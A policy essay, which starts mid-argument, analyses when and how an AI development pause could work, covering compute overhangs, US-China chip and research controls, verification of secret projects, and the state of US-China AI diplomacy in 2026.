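The figures also partly support OpenAI's argument. From early 2023 to early 2027, the largest training run grew about 600-fold, while the chip stock grew less than 40-fold. In 2023, all the world's AI chips running for 100 days could have supplied about 850 times the compute used in the largest run. By 2027, they could supply about 50 times as much as the largest run. Developers have therefore used up much of the spare hardware, as OpenAI expected.

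Companies bought so many chips in large part because AI succeeded commercially. If an AI system learned to do research tomorrow, it could run on nearly 40 times as much hardware as it could have in 2023. Starting sooner has left less room for training runs to grow suddenly, but it has probably increased the number of AI systems that could start doing research at once.

### Early in time or early in capability

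A pause can be early by the calendar but late relative to what AI can do. If AI does not surpass people until the late 2030s, a pause in 2027 would be early by the calendar. But Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research, and some of that automation has already happened. OpenAI said that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. It also said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a model that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

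The AI Futures Project defines "pacing the frontier" as controlling when developers build AI above a specified capability level. A government using this approach could let models improve until they reached a chosen level and then hold them there. Safety researchers would get stronger models to study, and the government would not have to guess the right year to pause.

Governments might need a year or two to negotiate a treaty. If the trend METR measured continued for two years, the tasks models can complete would grow from those that take a skilled person 27 hours to those that take about 2,700, which is more than a year of full-time work. If governments wanted to stop at tasks that take a working month, they would have less than ten months to agree on the treaty.

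Tests may also fail to show when models have reached the chosen level. Barnett notes that they often miss important abilities. A government that wants to stop just below a dangerous level therefore has to leave a wide margin. That margin and the time needed for negotiation could mean that even a late pause has to begin soon.

### Three current positions

Amodei, the AI Futures Project and MIRI all think AI is moving too fast, but they disagree about how to use the time a slowdown would provide.

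*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The essay gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the technology has great benefits, and developers can build it safely. Amodei would stop if he no longer believed it could be built safely. For now, the essay calls for slowing down during what it considers the most dangerous part of AI development, when alignment research can benefit most from the models available.

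Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. A pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious about negotiating a slowdown. If talks failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence.

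Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a similar plan for a single company. The company would stop capabilities research, move its staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if nobody else followed. Irving recognises that it might be hard to get a company to promise this, because the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was influencing anyone.

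A short conditional pause would not leave a large overhang. If feasible effective compute grew sixfold a year and talks failed after six months, the overhang would be about 2.4-fold. A company or government could close that gap gradually over the following year or two. The political effect is harder to estimate. A failed attempt might make people less willing to try again, or convince them that only a binding agreement would work.

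In Plan A's story, the United States and China make the deal in 2029, but the AI Futures Project would like something similar soon because it does not know how much time remains. The plan's longest pause would come much later, once models matched top human experts. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that vast numbers of these systems would then work on alignment, perhaps thinking much faster than people.

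This plan takes the case for waiting further than Amodei does, because it saves most of its time for a stage when AI could do the safety research. It also means creating systems that Barnett would define as catastrophically dangerous, since they could help build superintelligence. If the plan went wrong, governments could not verify that these systems had been deleted. Rodriguez and Cox report that the Plan A team sees a 5 to 20% chance of something like the plan happening, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, would still expect about a 15% chance of total catastrophe if it did.

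People who prefer the MIRI agreement's early halt have to explain how a world without stronger AI would solve alignment. One commenter on the announcement of Plan A suggests using the time to enhance human intelligence, so that wiser people can decide what to do next. A co-author of the plan replies that raising the whole population's intelligence as far as the commenter hopes is almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60. A small number of enhanced people might also use their abilities to build superintelligence faster.

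The best time for a long halt depends on whether people are likely to need AI's help to solve alignment. If they could solve it on their own in several decades, an early halt would give them that time while fewer dangerous models exist. If they need help from AI as capable as top experts, an early halt would have to end before alignment was solved so that such AI could be built, and governments would need to keep chips and unused algorithms from accumulating during the halt.

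## Can any design work without worldwide control of computing?

How long a pause can last depends on who takes part. A company or country can stop its own work, but its rivals carry on, and it has to decide how far to let them catch up. A worldwide treaty would remove that problem, but neither the US nor the Chinese government currently wants one. Smaller arrangements can still gain time, and how much depends on what outsiders can build in the meantime.

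### Four levels of coverage

| Who takes part | What they can hold down | What keeps growing elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Its own training runs, research and chip purchases | Rivals' models and methods, and the world's chip stock |
| One country | The same for every company within its borders, and some exports | Foreign models, methods and chip stocks |
| The few states that hold the chip supply chain | Nearly all new advanced chips, whoever the buyer is | Algorithms in other countries, China's own chip production and the use of chips already sold |
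| Nearly all states | Chips, large training runs and open research | Whatever secret projects own or discover |

The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could reduce the chip stock by limiting new chips, even for countries that had not joined any agreement, because advanced chips depend on their factories and machines. A company that buys fewer chips does not reduce the stock, because manufacturers can sell the same chips to somebody else. No small group of countries could limit progress in algorithms this way, because researchers can improve them in any country.

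Coverage also affects the overhang, because outsiders will soon overtake those taking part in a narrow pause and end it. The next table assumes that feasible effective compute grows sixfold a year, the rate used earlier, and that nobody limits chips or research. It also assumes that a leading company is three months ahead of its rivals. The other two times are rough estimates from Scher and colleagues, who put the second at "a couple of years".

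| Who pauses | Time until an outsider catches up | Overhang by then |
|---|---|---|
| One leading company | 3 months | 1.6 times |
| The United States | 6 months | 2.4 times |
| The United States and China | 2 years | 36 times |

Even a badly designed pause can leave only a small overhang if just one company or country takes part, but a pause by the United States and China would last long enough to leave a large one. It might also end in a hurry if a third party caught up. Limits on chips and research therefore become more important as more countries join.

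### When one company stops

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, and leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. The companies still faced pressure to keep going. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes a prisoner's dilemma in which no company wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, although OpenAI's chief executive said that safety concerns would delay its offering. AI shares fell in the days after the announcements.

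An agreement among companies would need a shared definition of slower development and a way for outsiders to check compliance. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) add that the government would have to remove legal barriers to such cooperation and make the rules binding. Leicht warns that if even one major developer stayed out, the risk would be almost as great as before. A national law would cover every domestic developer but leave foreign developers free to continue.

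### How much time an American pause would buy

Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. More recent measures of the American lead are broadly consistent with that estimate.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay that criticises the AI Futures Project's plan, estimates the lead at perhaps eight months. Its author is unsure whether the lead will grow or shrink.

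Test scores suggest a smaller gap. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which compared models on a site where users choose between two answers. The best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. On this scale, known as Elo, a 39-point lead means users prefer the higher-rated model about 55% of the time. The commentary's figure of 2.7% for the gap means little because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. By September, seven or eight of the site's top 20 models were Chinese, although American models held the first six places.

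These scores measure which answers people prefer in conversation, so they are weaker evidence about long tasks or AI research, where the American lead could be larger.

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead over China of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they enforced export controls better and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. Anthropic competes with those companies, so it has an interest in such policies. Its argument implies that the lead was shorter than 12 months at the time.

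Six to eight months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lead. The delay in dangerous AI could be longer, because a company that catches up still has to cover the remaining distance itself:

delay = (L + D) ÷ s − D

L is the American lead in months, D is the number of months the United States would need to get from today's frontier to a dangerous system, and s is the follower's speed as a fraction of the American pace. The table assumes L = 8 and D = 24.

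| Speed of the follower | Time until it builds the dangerous system | Delay compared with no pause |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the American pace | 32 months | 8 months |
| Three quarters | 43 months | 19 months |
| Half | 64 months | 40 months |

The pause gains only as much time as the length of the lead if the follower keeps up the American pace, but more than three years if the follower moves at half that pace.

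Chinese companies have stayed close behind American ones with much less computing power. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a US House committee that they had compensated with better algorithms and engineering. Many of their models activate only part of the network for each piece of text. But they have also been able to learn from stronger American models. Huxiu reports that in September US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. If American development stopped, Chinese companies would eventually run out of stronger models to learn from.

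A chip shortage could slow them further. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. By the formula given earlier for research progress, a developer with the same labour would have to lose almost 80% of its research compute before its software progress fell by half. The states in the supply chain could try to impose a shortage that large, but their controls would take time to work because China would keep its existing chips and its own factories. The controls would also give Chinese researchers an even stronger reason to find efficient methods, which other countries could then use.

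NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, objects to restraint, arguing that China gains most if it speeds up while everyone else slows down. This is a strong objection to a long American pause without China, but a weaker one to a short pause that ends if China refuses to reciprocate, or to a joint pause that also limits Chinese training.

NIPP also argues that arms-control methods do not suit AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over its inputs. Inspectors cannot count AI capability as they count missiles, but they can count two of the inputs NIPP names, compute and chip factories.

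### What a US-China agreement would leave out

Scher and colleagues expect that if the US and China paused without wider enforcement, the next closest developer would overtake them in a couple of years. They add that nobody knows how long it would take to get from the current frontier to superintelligence.

A simple calculation gives a similar period. Suppose a company in a third country has 100,000 H100-equivalents, less than 0.3% of the current chip stock. At the working speed used earlier, it would need 1.9 years to match the largest training run projected for early 2027, about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, the company could finish sooner by waiting eight months before it started, taking about 1.6 years in all. Its model would then be about as good as those the United States and China had when they stopped.

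A company with ten times as many chips could reach that point in about ten weeks. The agreement would therefore have to stop large data centres from moving to countries outside it. The states in the supply chain could help by refusing to sell chips to countries that did not accept inspections.

Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states. The coalition could offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose sanctions on those that refused. If necessary, it would suppress other projects. Worldwide control of computing would not require every state to sign, because a country with few chips and no way to buy more could do little outside the agreement for some years.

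The states that make the chips would have more bargaining power. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union to demand exemptions, security guarantees or access to technology in return for their help. Friedman criticises Plan A for treating worldwide participation as "surprisingly easy". A limit on chips is possible because there are few suppliers, but this also lets each supplier demand large concessions.

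### Could control of most chips be enough?

The best argument that a pause can work without complete control is that much of the world's computing power is in a few places. Colossus 2 alone has about 4% of the world's AI chips, if the current stock is 35 million H100-equivalents. Friedman, who doubts most of Plan A, accepts that large data centres, advanced chip production and power infrastructure are easier to observe than ordinary software development.

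Plan A estimates that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal, even if the government behind it had prepared competently. That project could not match the pre-deal frontier with the methods available when the deal began.

The 30-fold figure is hard to compare with the plan's estimate that inspectors would miss up to 1.5% of chips. If one project controlled all the missing chips, the leading companies would need to have held 45% of the world's chips to have 30 times as many. Several companies together might have held that share, but today the missing chips would equal a third of Colossus 2. The 30-fold margin therefore depends on the missing chips being split among many owners, or on the leading companies being much bigger when the deal begins.

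Even a 30-fold margin shrinks as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples each year and the project can use every improvement, it could train a model as good as the best ones from before the deal after log 30 ÷ log 3 = 3.1 years. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, it would take 1.5 years.

Limits on research would preserve the margin for longer. The table uses the rules discussed earlier, including Plan A's very rough estimate that 67% of algorithmic progress would reach secret projects if all research were public.

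| Research during the pause | Years if efficiency would otherwise triple each year | Years if it would otherwise improve tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Full pace, and the project can use everything | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Full pace, and 67% reaches the project | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Half pace, and 67% reaches the project | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| Pace cut by 90%, and the project can use everything | 31 | 15 |

The figures leave out the project's own discoveries. They are also based on a constant chip stock, although some chips would wear out and others might be added.

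Matching the old frontier might not be enough to build something dangerous. If a dangerous model needed 100 times the effective compute of the best model from before the deal, the total gap would be 3,000-fold. If efficiency kept improving at full pace and the project could use every new method, closing that gap would take 7.3 years with efficiency tripling each year, or 3.5 years with it improving tenfold each year.

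The same secret project would matter more under the MIRI agreement than under Plan A. Under the MIRI agreement, permitted training stays far below the old frontier, so a project that reached that frontier would have one of the best models in the world. Under Plan A, legal developers would have moved past it by then, and governments could use the better models to defend themselves. The MIRI agreement therefore relies more on its research ban.

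Controlling most chips could support a pause of a few years if limits on research were weak, or a much longer one if those limits worked. The Plan A team estimates about a 50% chance that the deal fails politically by 2040, and about a 10% chance that a secret project succeeds by then.

### Would the United States and China sign?

Friedman's main criticism of Plan A is that a shared interest is not enough to produce a deal. The United States and China may both fear losing control of AI, but they would still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who may inspect sites linked to the military. Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman thinks the United States would reject a deal with these concessions, and that China would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment.

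Better monitoring could not settle this dispute, because detecting that a country has broken a rule does not give it a reason to accept the rule. Friedman adds that the monitoring is far from ready. According to Plan A's own assessment, many essential systems don't exist, yet in the story they go from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

Friedman also doubts that either government could carry out its part. China's ruling party can direct companies and mobilise industry, but it would find it much harder to accept independent audits and disclose military work honestly. The United States has stronger courts and more private expertise, but a president cannot simply reorganise privately owned data centres. Congress controls spending, courts would hear the companies' claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

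Friedman also does not think that better information would necessarily persuade China's leaders. They might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI under an international regime.

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a similar doubt. China leads the United States in industries including batteries, electric cars, industrial robots and power generation, so its leaders may not believe that an eight-month gap in AI threatens them enough to justify one of the most invasive agreements in history.

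The essay's other main objection is that Plan A does not say how the two governments would settle disagreements. In one episode of the story, American regulators want to ban a new training method and Chinese regulators do not. The presidents bargain and threaten until China gives way. Most treaties exist partly to replace that kind of contest with agreed procedures, and countries would want such procedures before giving a rival the power to destroy their data centres. A government might also use that power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For instance, if China came to depend less on AI chips than the United States did, it could gain by triggering the destruction of data centres on both sides.

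One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. The author thinks that open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose. The author also accepts that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up or did not see a gap of a few months as dangerous. But the United States would then have more reason to want one, because the side falling behind generally gains most from an agreement.

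Either the United States or China might come to want a deal, but both have to want one at the same time. Some commentators expect China to accept equality in AI but never an agreement that makes American superiority permanent. Others doubt that the United States would accept equality. The best time to negotiate might therefore be when neither side is confident of winning.

Supporters of a deal also point out that what is politically possible can change quickly. Few people in January 2020 expected the lockdowns and enormous cash payments that governments introduced within months. A crisis could similarly make an AI agreement possible, and governments would do better with a plan ready. But the pandemic measures were mostly national and temporary, whereas an AI agreement would have to bind two rivals for years after the crisis had passed.

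Friedman reports that Plan A's authors individually put its chance of happening at between 3% and 15%. Scher and colleagues present the MIRI agreement as a goal that governments could approach in stages.

### What the two governments say now

The US government wants to stay ahead of China in AI. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy with a licence. Bessent said China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own chip industry, which was probably many years behind. That week the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again, including those on overseas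 data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

House Speaker Mike Johnson similarly said in September that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*.

China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering", according to Leicht and Singer. Chinese experts quoted by Qi argue that Americans want to contain China whether or not they want to slow down. Amodei's essay gave them some grounds for suspicion, since it also discussed how to preserve the American lead. Singer still thinks Beijing's position could change if Chinese companies begin to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

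In public, Chinese officials support cooperation on rules. According to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in October that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to develop and govern AI together and keep it under human control. In September, a ministry spokesperson said China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI but was willing to keep talking to Washington (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Neither statement commits China to any limit on chips, training or research.

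Expectations of an agreement to slow AI were low before Trump and Xi met in Washington in September. Forlini's *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reported that both presidents seemed uninterested in a slowdown and perhaps hostile to it. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was slightly more hopeful and advised readers not to rule the two men out.

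At the summit, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but the summit did not produce a slowdown. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are nearly identical, though the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

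Huxiu describes an incident that shows why such a channel might be useful. In spring 2026, according to a CNN report, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. US forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. The two governments have not publicly linked the channel to this incident. They had also not agreed on who would decide whether an incident was serious enough to report, and the American side kept chip export controls off the agenda.

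In November the presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect this commitment. The agreement restricts how their armed forces may use AI but leaves both countries free to build stronger systems and buy or make more chips.

### Steps short of a treaty

Some supporters of a slowdown would use the dialogue to prepare for limits that neither government accepts yet. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, did not expect the talks to produce a treaty but urged the two sides to discuss their fears of losing control of AI and ways to moderate the pace of its development. IFP recommends that the two governments jointly write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability and prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes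 to work together on the technical side.

Even this would be difficult. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the talks are vulnerable to suspicions about each side's intentions, what inspectors might learn and who would gain an advantage. The talks also began unevenly, because Beijing announced them as a formal result of the presidents' meeting in May while Washington at first issued no matching statement.

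Friedman favours a gradual approach too. The United States and China would begin with narrow duties, such as notifying each other of certain activities, giving inspectors limited access to declared civilian data centres and running common tests for specific catastrophic abilities. The United States could relax some export controls in return, and restore them if China did not comply. Each side would have to give a set period of notice before withdrawing, and domestic laws would help the agreement survive a change of leader.

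At first, none of these steps would limit the stock of chips or algorithms. They could give both governments an agreed count of some large data centres, which a limit on chips would need, and practice at settling disputes before the stakes rose. They would do little about algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold each year, a given set of chips would be 243 times as useful for training after five years of preparation. Governments that started with chip inspections alone would therefore have to worry about much smaller clusters by the time they agreed on a pause.
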